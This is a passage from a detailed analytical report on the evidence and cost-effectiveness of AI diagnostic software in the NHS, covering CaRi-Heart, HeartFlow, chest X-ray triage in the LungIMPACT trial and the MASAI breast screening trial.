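The case for benefit is weaker for drugs other than statins. The 8% of surveyed patients who would have had further treatment were already on the maximum statin dose. Most of the added treatment would have been colchicine, an anti-inflammatory drug that seems a natural match for software that detects inflammation. Colchicine had no UK licence for this purpose in 2023. According to NICE's 2026 scope, experts said that British doctors rarely use it to prevent heart disease and that the evidence is limited. Tsiachristas and colleagues left colchicine out of their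 main analysis.

### Outcome

All this is still only predicted to prevent heart attacks and deaths, and the closest evidence to a test is observational. In an earlier study, patients with high inflammation had nearly 19 times the risk of cardiac death of patients with low inflammation if they did not start a statin after their scan, and about 3 times the risk if they did. The modelling study cites this as support. But the comparison is not fair, because doctors and patients chose who took a statin, and people who start a preventive drug and keep taking it tend to differ in other ways that affect survival.

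Randomised evidence on related tests is mixed. In the SCOT-HEART trial, reported in 2018, adding a CT coronary angiogram to standard care for stable chest pain cut heart attacks and deaths from coronary disease over five years from 3.9% of patients to 2.3%. Many cardiologists attribute this to better preventive treatment after the scan. A study presented in August 2026 used another scan measurement, the amount of calcium in the coronary arteries, to decide who should start a statin. Major cardiovascular events were no less common than when doctors relied on traditional risk factors, according to the European Society of Cardiology's *New data presented on the use of coronary artery calcium* (2026). Calcium and inflammation are different signs of disease, so this result does not refute the case for CaRi-Heart, but it does show that using better information to choose patients for statins may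 not lead to fewer events.

In 2023 the committee thought a trial would have to be very large and long, and clinical experts warned that treatment could change before the results were available. The committee therefore agreed to accept linked evidence. It also wanted a study that treated people with high and low inflammation and measured their cardiac events, but nobody had supplied one by late 2025.

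The model's results imply a fall of 7% or 8% in all major cardiac events combined, which gives a rough idea of the size of trial required. A trial with two equal groups would need to record about 5,000 events to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small. At the rate in the ORFAN cohort, around 2.7% of patients a year, this means following about 40,000 people for five years. That is only about an eighth of the number who have the scan in England in a single year, and the ORFAN researchers have shown that they can trace outcomes through national registries. The NHS could run such a trial while hospitals adopt the software in stages, although assigning whole hospitals at random would require more patients than assigning individuals.

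### How the model turns the links into QALYs

Tsiachristas and colleagues, several of whom worked for Caristo, combined the evidence in two steps. A decision tree first divides patients by whether they have obstructive disease and by their CaRi-Heart category, and then by whether the report leads to a new statin, a higher dose or no change. Each group then enters a Markov model, a simulation in which people either stay in their current health state or move to another every three months for 30 years, with fixed probabilities. The states are no obstructive disease, obstructive disease, heart attack, stroke, heart failure, cardiac death and death from another cause. Each state has a yearly cost and a utility, so the model can add up costs and QALYs with and without the software.

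The model's probabilities of moving between health states come from events in the 3,393 ORFAN patients, and statins reduce them by the amounts in the meta-analysis. Median follow-up was 7.7 years, so about three quarters of the simulated 30 years is extrapolated. For every 5,000 patients scanned, the model predicts 129 fewer cardiac deaths (a 12% fall), or one avoided for about every 39 patients who get a CaRi-Heart report. It also predicts 96 fewer heart attacks (11%), 68 fewer cases of heart failure (4%) and 22 fewer strokes (4%).

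Patients gain an average of 0.21 QALY, from 13.88 to 14.09, or about 11 weeks of full health. Most patients gain nothing. If all the benefit goes to the 37% whose statin treatment changes, they gain an average of nearly 0.6 QALY.

The researchers calculated the cost per QALY at three possible prices:

| Price per scan | Extra cost per patient | Published ICER | Extra cost ÷ 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
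| £300 | £293 | £1,371 | £1,395 |
| £500 | £493 | £2,307 | £2,348 |
| £700 | £693 | £3,244 | £3,300 |

The last column differs from the published ratios because the researchers divided by the unrounded gain. Working backwards from their ratios gives about 0.2137 QALY, which rounds to 0.21. The extra cost is always £7 below the price of the software. In the model, lifetime savings from avoided heart disease therefore almost cancel out the cost of additional treatment, and the NHS effectively pays the price of the software for the health gain.

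### How wrong the model could be

All the published ratios are far below the £20,000 at which the HealthTech range starts. The researchers tested this result by changing one assumption at a time, with the price at £700:

| Assumption changed | QALYs gained | ICER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | £3,244 |
| Doctors without the software follow NICE's guideline fully | 0.22 | £3,103 |
| Patients at very high risk also take colchicine | 0.39 | £1,837 |
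| Only patients without obstructive disease get a report | 0.24 | £2,898 |
| Statins work half as well | 0.11 | £6,592 |
| The software changes half as many risk categories | 0.11 | £6,522 |

The article's text gives £5,522 for the last test, but its table gives £6,522. The table must be right, because an extra cost of £696 divided by half of 0.2137 is about £6,500. The researchers also drew 1,000 random sets of inputs, with each input taken from its plausible range, and every set produced a ratio below £20,000.

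A simpler test is to find the smallest health gain that would justify the software's price. At £25,000 per QALY, an extra cost of £693 needs a gain of £693 ÷ £25,000, or about 0.028 QALY. That is 13% of the modelled gain and equal to about ten days of full health. At £20,000 per QALY, the same cost needs a gain of 0.035 QALY, or 16% of the modelled gain. The model could therefore overstate the benefit sixfold and CaRi-Heart would still be good value at the highest price. At £300 a scan, the model could overstate it more than fourteenfold.

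This margin is the best argument for NICE's decision, because the committee only had to believe that the true gain was unlikely to be less than about a sixth of the estimated 0.21. Many of the weaknesses in the survey and the borrowed treatment effect are too small to matter on their own.

Together, these assumptions could matter. The main analysis assumes that everybody keeps taking their statins. Suppose instead that many patients stop, so that statins work half as well as assumed, and that half of the recorded changes in treatment came from the survey's design. The gain falls to a quarter of the original estimate, and the ICER rises to about £13,000. If half of the remaining new statin users would now get the drug anyway under the 2023 guideline, the ICER doubles to about £26,000. Tsiachristas and colleagues call their scenarios of halved effects "unlikely to be realistic", but they ran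 their tests separately, and none of these three assumptions is extreme. They also did not test the 2023 guideline. NICE points out that their scenario of full compliance uses the earlier version.

The model also assumes that patients' medication does not change later in life, which may favour the software more than any of the assumptions above. QRISK3 rises with age, and many patients whom the guideline does not yet cover will pass 10% within a few years and be offered a statin by their GP. For them, CaRi-Heart brings the drug forward by perhaps five years, yet the model counts decades of treatment as its benefit. None of the five tests covers this. Modelling it would require only a rule for when patients in the comparison group start treatment, which published data on how risk rises with age would provide.

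The model also leaves out any distress that the result causes. None of its health states covers someone who is well but has learned that they are at high risk. Patients and experts have told NICE that a high score could cause anxiety, and experts in 2026 added that a documented risk might affect someone's job or insurance. As an illustration, if taking a statin and being labelled high-risk lowered utility by 0.01 for life in the 37% of patients whose treatment changes, the average loss would be around 0.06 QALY, more than a quarter of the modelled gain. A high score could also benefit patients if it persuaded them to take their tablets or stop smoking.

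Some of the model's assumptions lower the software's estimated benefit. The model assumes that a first heart attack doesn't raise a patient's risk of another event, although it does, so it probably understates the value of preventing the first. It also leaves out any benefit from changes in diet or exercise. These omissions are unlikely to outweigh the benefit the model attributes to decades of statin treatment, but no one has published a version that accounts for both.

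### The cost of being wrong

NICE's review includes the researchers' estimate of CaRi-Heart's budget impact at £700 a scan. The last two columns of this table compare the health that the model predicts from each year's scans with the health that the same money would buy elsewhere at £20,000 per QALY:

| Year | Share of scans analysed | Cost | QALYs predicted, over patients' lifetimes | QALYs the money would buy elsewhere |
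|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | £2.8 million | 900 | 140 |
| 2 | 5% | £7.1 million | 2,200 | 350 |
| 3 | 10% | £14.2 million | 4,300 | 710 |
| 4 | 15% | £22.0 million | 6,700 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 20% | £30.2 million | 9,200 | 1,500 |

The estimated cost is about £76 million over five years, but this includes at most a fifth of the patients the guidance covers. Analysing 300,000 scans a year at £700 each would cost £210 million before any discount, more than five times the £40 million that triggers a negotiation over a medicine. NHS trusts would pay this within the year, while the health gains would arrive over decades.

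If the true gain were a tenth of the prediction, analysing every scan would produce about 6,400 QALYs a year and displace about 10,500 for other patients. If the prediction is right, it would produce about 64,000. Because the possible gain is so large, it is reasonable to start using CaRi-Heart now and measure outcomes while uptake is still low, which would limit the loss if the model is wrong. A lower price would also reduce the possible loss. At £300 a scan, the software would break even with a gain of only 0.015 QALY per scan, and the full programme would cost £90 million a year.

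### HeartFlow: a modelled saving put to the test

Researchers have tested a model's prediction for HeartFlow FFRCT, another program that analyses heart CT scans. The program estimates how far a narrowing in a coronary artery reduces blood flow. Cardiologists otherwise assess this with an invasive angiogram, passing a thin tube into the heart's arteries to measure the pressure on each side of the narrowing. If the estimated flow is adequate, the patient can avoid the procedure.

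NICE recommended HeartFlow in February 2017 for patients with recent stable chest pain, based on a model in which it saved £214 a patient, mainly through fewer invasive procedures. NICE updated the costs and estimated savings in 2021 and still lists the software as an option.

Curzen and colleagues (2021) tested the economic claim in FORECAST, a trial that randomly assigned 1,400 patients at 11 British centres to either standard care or a CT scan followed by HeartFlow analysis where needed. Fewer patients had an invasive angiogram in the HeartFlow group (19%) than in the standard group (25%), in line with the model's assumption. But total heart-related costs over nine months were £114 a patient higher with HeartFlow. The 95% confidence interval ran from a saving of £112 to an extra cost of £337, so the trial did not show that the strategy costs more, but a saving as large as NICE's £214 looks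 unlikely. Angina and quality of life improved equally in both groups, and rates of major cardiac events and strokes were similar, at 10.2% with HeartFlow and 10.6% with standard care.

The comparison partly explains this result. Almost all patients in the HeartFlow group had a CT scan first, compared with 63% in the standard group, so the trial compared two care pathways rather than the same scan with and without the software. The extra scans and analyses cost at least as much as the avoided angiograms saved. Hospitals that already scan everyone first might see a different result.

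The NHS paid for HeartFlow nationally, which allowed a much larger study in ordinary practice. The FISH&CHIPS study (Fairbairn et al., 2025) followed about 90,500 patients who had a heart CT scan at English hospitals before or after HeartFlow became available there. The share who went on to have an invasive angiogram fell from 16.0% to 14.9%, a 7% relative reduction after adjusting for differences between patients. Other heart tests fell from 189 to 167 per 1,000 patients. Deaths from all causes and from cardiovascular disease did not differ after adjustment, which suggests that avoiding the procedures was safe.

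Hospitals used the HeartFlow software on about 7,900 of the roughly 55,000 patients scanned after its introduction. By the unadjusted figures, they avoided about 1,800 angiograms and other tests, or about one for every four analyses. From avoided tests alone, the software would save money only if each avoided test cost more than about four analyses. Medical practice also changed in other ways over those years, and a before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate those changes from the effect of the software.

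## Chest X-ray triage: faster reports, no faster diagnosis

NICE recommended HeartFlow on the basis of an economic model, but there was too little evidence to build one for software that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays. In September 2023 NICE concluded that these products needed more research, so the NHS should not pay for them from its core budget. Thirteen of the products are still on NICE's list. Hospitals already using the software could continue if they evaluated it properly and a clinician still reviewed the X-rays.

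Companies sell chest X-ray software for use with patients whose GP has sent them for an X-ray, often because of a persistent cough. A radiologist or specially trained radiographer usually reports on the image after the patient has gone home. If it looks suspicious, the patient has a CT scan and then sees a specialist. The software can mark abnormalities that the reader might miss. It can also move suspicious X-rays to the front of the reading list, which is called triage or prioritisation.

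Colquitt, Jordan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence for NICE in *Artificial intelligence software for analysing chest X-ray images*. They searched the literature up to January 2023 and data from the companies for studies in which specialists read X-rays requested by GPs both with and without the software, and found none. Six studies of other kinds suggested that readers using the software might detect a larger share of lung cancers, but the number of cancers detected did not differ significantly, and none of the six measured what happened to patients. The reviewers could only sketch a cost-effectiveness model because they lacked data for steps all along the care pathway.

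NICE also saw ways the software could do harm. A reader might trust it and miss a cancer, or send healthy people for CT scans that worry them and take up scanner time. Reading might also take longer.

### Two rounds of public money

Ministers had announced the AI Diagnostic Fund three months before NICE's verdict. According to the UK government's *£21 million to roll out artificial intelligence across the NHS*, trusts could bid for any AI diagnostic tool that offered value for money. Nobody could have shown this for chest X-ray tools, since NICE's reviewers had just failed to find the data. The money went to tools for chest X-rays and chest CT scans in 12 groups of hospitals. These groups cover 64 trusts according to NHS England's *AI Diagnostic Fund* page, or 66 according to the fund's evaluators.

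NICE said that hospitals should not use the software for clinical decisions until there was more evidence, but all the hospitals that the evaluators later studied were using it to support such decisions. In principle, the fund was compatible with NICE's verdict, because the money was ring-fenced. NICE lists the fund as a source of the missing evidence. Trusts were to evaluate the tools in service, and the NHS would collect their figures nationally. NHS England also required every trust to report "benefits metrics" on a standard template.

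The second round of funding came in June 2026. In *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026), the Department of Health and Social Care described the X-ray software as "proven technology" and promised £20 million to expand it from about half of England's trusts to all of them by 2029. A further £8.1 million pays for research on six AI and digital technologies at 13 sites.

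As evidence, ministers cited early data in which radiologists analysed scans in four days on average, compared with eight days previously for the most complex cases. This before-and-after comparison covers a selected group of scans and measures the time to a report, not to a diagnosis. Eleven weeks earlier, a large randomised trial had found that faster reports did not lead to faster diagnosis.

### What evaluators found in the hospitals

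The 2023 announcement implied that the tools would help hospitals treat people more quickly "this winter", but only 24 of the 66 trusts were using them by November 2024, 17 months after the launch. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, interviewed 51 staff, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents to find out why. Buying the software, connecting it to local systems and getting it approved all took time from people who already had full-time jobs. Because of the delays, the evaluators could not yet study the effect on patients. Only eight of the 11 networks they examined had submitted benefits metrics, and these covered the period before the software arrived.

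A second evaluation did look at effects. Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, planned to study three trusts in depth and up to nine more in less detail. The team discussed its results in the Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026). Where the team could measure it, the software had prioritised about 90% of the images that were highly suspicious for cancer. Hospitals were more likely to report images of suspected cancer within 24 hours than less urgent images. Any hospital that sorts its X-rays by urgency would hope to see this difference, so it does not show how much the software added.

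The number of patients sent for follow-up rose in some trusts and fell in others, and the evaluators could not say why. Results were better in trusts without serious shortages of CT capacity. Staff generally liked having the tools as a second check. One trust had to stop using its tool when the supplier went bankrupt.

Costs were lower and health was slightly better with the software than in the period just before it arrived, but the evaluators called the gain in QALYs "negligible". When the QALY gain is close to zero, the net monetary benefit is almost entirely the money saved. Here, the estimated saving comes from a before-and-after comparison with incomplete records of installation costs. Any freed staff time included in the saving counts only if hospitals put that time to use.

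Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, one of the evaluators, was most surprised by how badly equipped many trusts were to monitor the software's effect. Their ability to do this had apparently played no part in deciding which trusts got the money, so the fund could not be relied on to fill the gaps NICE had identified.

### The LungIMPACT trial

The best evidence comes from a trial that ran alongside the roll-out. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested qXR, a program made by the Indian company Qure.ai, at five English NHS trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. The analysis included 93,326 X-rays requested by GPs, from 86,945 patients. More than half of the X-rays came from Leicester.

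At each trust, the researchers randomly assigned each weekday, rather than each patient, to be a priority day or an ordinary day. On priority days, the software sent an alert to the reading list whenever it suspected an abnormality, so that staff could report that X-ray at once. On ordinary days, the software sent no alert but still analysed every X-ray, and the reader saw its marks when the image came up in the usual order. The trial therefore compared AI with and without prioritisation. The hospitals did not ask for individual consent, which kept routines close to normal and avoided a sample made up only of volunteers. Patients could opt out, and one did.

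| Median time from X-ray | Priority days | Ordinary days |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To CT, all patients who had one | 53 days | 53 days |
| To CT, scans within 14 days only | 8 days | 8 days |
| To urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| To diagnosis of lung cancer | 44 days | 46 days |
| To start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

The 13-hour gain in reporting time is the only difference in the table that is hard to attribute to chance. The stage of the cancers at diagnosis did not differ. English guidelines call for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. Hospitals did 88 same-day scans on priority days and 84 on ordinary days.

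The median wait for a CT scan (53 days) was longer than the median time to diagnosis (44 and 46 days), even though diagnosis normally follows the scan, because the figures describe different people. The wait for a scan covers all 13,347 patients who had one at any point after their X-ray, whatever the reason. Many were scanned weeks later because they had gone to an emergency department or seen a chest specialist about something else. When the researchers checked records by hand, they found that the X-ray had never triggered a scan done more than 14 days later. They had counted all the scans because a falsely reassuring result from the software might have delayed some of them. The time to diagnosis covers only the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer, most of whom moved through the system much faster. When both the software and the reader had called the X-ray abnormal, the median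 was 8 days to the CT scan and 38 days to the diagnosis.

The negative result is very firm for time to CT but less certain for time to diagnosis. The 95% confidence interval for time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, or about a week either way, so a gain of several days is still possible. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a ten-day reduction and recruited enough patients to do so.

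The trial's counts do point to some effect, as 3.4% of patients on priority days had a CT scan within 14 days, against 3.0% on ordinary days. Comparing waiting times only among people who had a scan misses this difference, because it is in how many people were scanned. The alerts may have led to earlier scans for some patients, or to extra scans. There were no more cancer diagnoses on priority days (269) than on ordinary days (289).

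The 13 hours may also overstate the software's benefit. Reports took about two days, so X-rays from priority days and ordinary days sat on the same reading list. Moving up an X-ray from a priority day could delay one from an ordinary day, which would lengthen the waits in the comparison group. Reordering the list does not change the average wait across all X-rays if each one takes as long to read as before.

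### Why 13 hours disappear

Thirteen hours is about 1% of the median 46 days that patients on ordinary days waited for a diagnosis. Even if diagnosis had come a full 13 hours sooner, the median would have fallen only to about 45.5 days. Waiting times in the trial varied so much that detecting a change this small would take more than 200,000 patients with lung cancer.

Faster X-ray reports may not speed up diagnosis at all. Suppose a clinic has 20 appointments a week and a permanent waiting list. If every patient's report arrives 13 hours sooner, they all join the list 13 hours sooner in the same order, get the same appointments as before, and spend 13 more hours on the list. Moving some patients up the list would help them, but only by making others wait longer.

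Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, said in a statement from his London hospital trust (UCLH, 2026): "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." The next steps he listed were telling the patient, the CT appointment, the clinic slot and the meeting where specialists agree on a plan.

The trial's figures give a rough idea of how much each step could contribute. For patients whose X-ray both the software and the reader called abnormal, about 30 of the 38 days came after the CT scan:

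| Change to the pathway | Most it could save | Share of 38 days |
|---|---|---|
| Report 13 hours sooner | half a day | 1% |
| Report at once | 2 days | 5% |
| CT scan on the day of the X-ray | 8 days | 21% |
| Half the time from CT to diagnosis | 15 days | 39% |

The savings overlap, and medians do not subtract exactly, but the order is clear. The table also shows a limit that could have been worked out before the trial began. Reports took about two days, so reordering the reading list could not save more than that by itself. Saving the ten days that the researchers hoped for would have required hospitals to respond to faster reports with faster scans, which they rarely did.

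### Testing the queue before buying

A hospital can do this calculation for its own patients before it signs a contract. The simplest version is a formula from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. For a single scanner with requests arriving at random and scans of varying length, the average wait is:

Average wait in days = requests per day ÷ (capacity per day × (capacity per day − requests per day))

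Suppose a scanner can handle 20 patients a day. With 19 requests a day, the average wait is about one day. With 19.8, it is about five days. This 4% rise in demand adds four days because a scanner that is almost always busy has little spare time to clear a backlog. If the new software causes the rise by flagging more healthy people, the added wait is about seven times the 13 hours it saves in the reading room. Raising capacity to 21 patients a day brings the wait back below one day. In this example, the hospital would do better to pay for one more scan a day than for faster reports.

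Real pathways have several queues, weekly clinics and urgent patients who go first, so analysts usually simulate them. They take the dates of each step from the hospital's records and write a program in which imaginary patients arrive at the recorded rate, join each list and wait for a free slot. If the program reproduces the hospital's actual waits, they can rerun it with faster reports, more CT requests or an extra clinic and see how the time to diagnosis changes. They repeat each run many times to see how much of any difference is due to chance.

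The simulation cannot predict whether radiologists will act on an alert, or how many more scans they will order because of one. Analysts have to assume a range of values for both, which a short pilot can narrow. A simulation also needs accurate dates for every step, and the evaluators of the AI Diagnostic Fund found that many trusts had trouble getting such data. Without these dates, a trust will not be able to tell later whether its software has shortened any step.

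### What the trial left untested

Supporters of chest X-ray software can object that LungIMPACT tested only a change in reading order, and that the researchers deliberately left the rest of the pathway unchanged. Woznitza and colleagues accept this, but argue that requiring hospitals to read every flagged X-ray before the patient left would have tested a new pathway more than the software. They conclude only that hospitals using AI for chest X-rays in this setting should not pay for prioritisation.

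But the hospitals were free to act faster. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), staff on priority days might ask patients to wait for the result and send them for a CT scan the same day. Same-day scans were rare because the hospitals lacked the capacity or the routines to provide them. The government's roll-out mostly puts the same kind of software into the same kind of hospital, so the trial is a good guide to what its funding will achieve.

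A better argument for the software is that it might help readers find cancers. The trial could not test this properly because readers in both groups saw the software's marks. *Health Economic Analysis Plan* (Clarke and Ndwandwe, 2025) uses reporting without AI as the main comparator because that was still the usual practice nationally. The trial did not randomise any X-rays to reporting without AI, so the comparison will depend on modelling.

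The trial gives some indication of how much time better detection might save. In 53 of the 558 patients with cancer, the software had marked something on an X-ray that the reader reported as normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for their diagnosis, 68 days longer than patients whose X-rays both the software and the reader had called abnormal. Removing that gap for all 53 would save about 3,600 days of waiting in total, while shortening the wait by 13 hours for all 558 patients would save about 300 days.

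This is an upper limit. The researchers did not plan the comparison in advance, and "abnormal" covered any finding, such as an enlarged heart, so the software had not necessarily marked the tumour. The researchers know of only a few cases where the reader clearly made a mistake. Readers also have good reason to dismiss many of the software's marks. The software and the final report disagreed on 30% of X-rays, and when experts reviewed these disagreements, they judged 82% of the software's marks for nodules (small spots on the lung) to be false. They found something that needed action in 4,994 of the 26,505 X-rays they reviewed. The article's summary gives 6,750, but that includes 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.

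Other tools might do better or worse than qXR. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* reports that missed cancers and false alarms both varied widely among seven commercial tools tested on about 5,200 X-rays from GP patients at one British centre. A more accurate tool would improve detection but would probably make little difference to the order in which X-rays are read, because qXR had already flagged about 90% of patients with cancer.

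### A trial with automatic CT booking

There is some evidence that a faster pathway can speed up diagnosis. In an earlier trial by members of the same team, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones straight for a CT scan. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Only 49 patients in the trial had lung cancer, all at one site. The 31-day reduction is also longer than the wait for a CT scan in LungIMPACT, so either later steps also sped up or chance exaggerated the effect.

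When a service introduces AI and a new pathway together, a study of the change cannot separate their effects. At one trust, the time from X-ray to CT fell from 6 days to 3.6, but the trust had also reorganised its service. In a Scottish service with 68 lung cancers, the average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51, but the service had also added a radiologist, administrative support and a person to guide patients through the pathway. Its costs rose by £3.59 per X-ray. Scotland's health technology agency, SHTG (2024), suggested that the Scottish NHS consider a national evaluation of how AI could add most value within an agreed pathway.

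The LungIMPACT team now wants an AI alert to trigger the CT booking, clinical review and referral before the patient leaves the department. A trial of this would need at least three groups. One would have usual care. In the second, radiographers would read X-rays immediately, without AI, and book a CT scan for any suspicious ones. In the third, the software would choose which X-rays radiographers read immediately. If the AI group did better than usual care but no better than the second group, the faster diagnosis would be due to the booking. The software could still be worth buying if it achieved the same result with fewer immediate readings, since staff cannot provide them for everyone.

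The researchers would have to count all lung cancers, including the one in ten that the software does not flag, and measure waits for everyone else who needs the scanner, because these patients might wait longer if flagged patients take the CT slots. A shorter time to diagnosis would also be only a surrogate outcome. Most lung tumours take months to double in size, so a diagnosis ten days sooner might spare patients some anxiety without changing the stage of their cancer or how long they live.

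A small health gain could justify the software's price. At £3.59 per X-ray and one cancer for every 167 X-rays, the software adds about £600 per cancer diagnosed. At £20,000 per QALY, this is worth paying if each patient with cancer gains 0.03 QALY, or about 11 days of full health. The Scottish figure comes from a single service and might differ elsewhere, but it suggests that the price is a smaller obstacle than the lack of any measured benefit.

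Showing a change in stage at diagnosis would take a bigger trial than LungIMPACT. About 25% of lung cancers are found at an early stage. Detecting a rise to 30% would require a trial with about 2,500 cancers across two groups, which means more than 400,000 X-rays, and more still if whole hospitals were randomised. English GPs request about 2.2 million chest X-rays a year. Ministers have already decided to bring the software to the remaining trusts by 2029, so they could randomise the order in which trusts get it and which of them get automatic booking at the same time. The results would give NICE much of the evidence it needs for the technology appraisal that ministers have requested.

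## Breast screening: a large randomised trial

LungIMPACT did not settle whether AI helps readers find more cancers. MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial, tested this by comparing reading with and without AI in about 106,000 women. Its final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using AI found more cancers at screening, raised no more false alarms and did little more than half the reading. Nobody yet knows whether women screened with AI live longer, and it is not clear how many of the extra cancers would ever have harmed them.

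### Two readers, and where the software fits

The NHS invites women aged 50 to 71 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years. Two specialists read each woman's images, and if they disagree about recalling her for more tests, a third reader or a panel decides. The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) reports that more than two million British women attend each year, fewer than 1% of mammograms show cancer, and screening prevents about 1,300 deaths a year.

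A second reader catches some of the cancers the first one misses, but double reading still misses many. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme, which used double reading, detected only 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. Double reading also takes a lot of radiologists' time, which is scarce, and nearly all the images they read are normal.

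Software can replace one of the two readers, act as a third, or select which images need two. The MASAI researchers chose the last of these. Their program, Transpara, gave each examination in the AI group a score from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of cancer. One radiologist, instead of the usual two, read those scoring 1 to 9, about 90% of the total, and two read those scoring 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

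### What the trial found

The researchers randomly assigned women who came for screening between April 2021 and December 2022 to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. The table combines the results in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, with counts from the team's 2025 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*:

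| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. Most are found because the woman notices a lump or another symptom.

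The 44% cut in reading work was first reported in a 2023 interim analysis of 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the difference in detection, 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI against 5.1 without, just missed statistical significance. The researchers used the interim analysis to check that detection had not fallen, since the scans of most women in the AI group had one fewer reader. Counting the interval cancers took two more years.

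### Non-inferiority

The main aim of MASAI was to find out whether AI-supported reading led to more interval cancers than double reading. It was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than an amount fixed in advance. This design suits a technology whose main attraction is saving work, because a programme might reasonably adopt such a technology if results for patients stay the same.

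The non-inferiority margin was 20%. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. The data are compatible with 35% fewer interval cancers or 18% more. The 12% reduction is the best single estimate, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.41).

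The margin is a judgement about how much harm would be tolerable. In a programme that screens two million women a year at the Swedish rate of 1.76 per 1,000, a 20% rise would mean about 700 more interval cancers a year. Anyone who considers that too many would need a stricter margin and a larger trial. The result is still reassuring, because any change in interval cancers is most likely to be a decrease.

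### What the extra cancers are

Finding more cancers does not in itself benefit women, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms before the woman died of something else. Detecting one of these is called overdiagnosis. The woman gains nothing from the diagnosis and may have surgery, radiotherapy and years of hormone tablets. Doctors cannot tell which patients are overdiagnosed, so they treat nearly everyone whose cancer is detected.

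Screening already causes a good deal of overdiagnosis. In 2012 an independent British panel led by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot estimated that inviting 10,000 women to screening for 20 years from age 50 prevents 43 deaths from breast cancer and overdiagnoses 129 women. The panel stressed that both figures were uncertain. A more sensitive method could improve or worsen the ratio of deaths prevented to women overdiagnosed.

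Interval cancers are a better surrogate outcome than the detection rate because nearly all of them have caused symptoms, so few can be overdiagnosed, and they tend to grow faster than cancers found at screening. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, the number of interval cancers should fall, whereas finding only extra harmless ones would raise detection and leave that number unchanged. Something like this happened when programmes moved from film to digital mammography. A 2021 meta-analysis by Rachel Farber and colleagues found that detection rose by about one cancer per 2,000 women and recalls also rose, but interval cancers hardly changed.

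In MASAI, radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening than those without it, and the AI group later had about 11 fewer interval cancers (roughly 82 against 93). That leaves about 65 extra diagnoses. Without AI, some of these women would have had their cancer found at the next screening round, others years later, and others never. The trial's published results don't show how many women fall into each group. The next round would help if radiologists read both groups' mammograms in the same way, because fewer cancers should then turn up in the AI group if the extra ones were real cancers found early.

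The gain in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, has the same weakness. The researchers calculated sensitivity as the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. If AI had prevented no interval cancers and all 76 extra cancers were harmless, sensitivity would still have risen to 338 ÷ (338 + 93), or 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement could therefore have occurred without benefiting anyone.

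There are reasons to think some of the benefit is real. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread beyond the duct or lobule where they began. Doctors worry most about overdiagnosis with in situ disease. The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Thirty-eight were larger than 2 centimetres or otherwise advanced, compared with 48 in the double-reading group, and 43 were of the more aggressive biological types, compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues describe these differences but did not test them for significance.

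*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) concludes that the extra cancers suggest "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis", because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Small size and lack of spread are limited evidence for this, because they are typical both of cancers that screening catches in time to save a life and of cancers that would never have spread.

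### What it would take to show fewer deaths

Trials of screening itself have measured deaths. The UK Age trial assigned about 160,000 women to yearly mammograms from around age 40 or to no screening until 50. In the first ten years, deaths from breast cancers diagnosed during the trial's screening period were 25% lower in the screened group. Adding AI to an existing programme would have a much smaller effect, so detecting it would require a much larger trial.

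By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 2.3 million women, in two equal groups, to show that AI reduces deaths from breast cancer. Screening prevents about 1,300 deaths for every two million British women who attend, or 0.65 per 1,000. If that benefit rose in proportion to MASAI's 9% gain in sensitivity, AI would prevent another 0.06 deaths per 1,000 women screened, or one for every 17,000. A woman has three or four screens in ten years, so the gain over that time would be about 0.2 per 1,000. If 3 women in 1,000 would otherwise die of breast cancer in those ten years, the trial would have to detect a fall from 3.0 to 2.8 per 1,000. The women would all have to stay in their groups for the ten years, during which the software would change several times.

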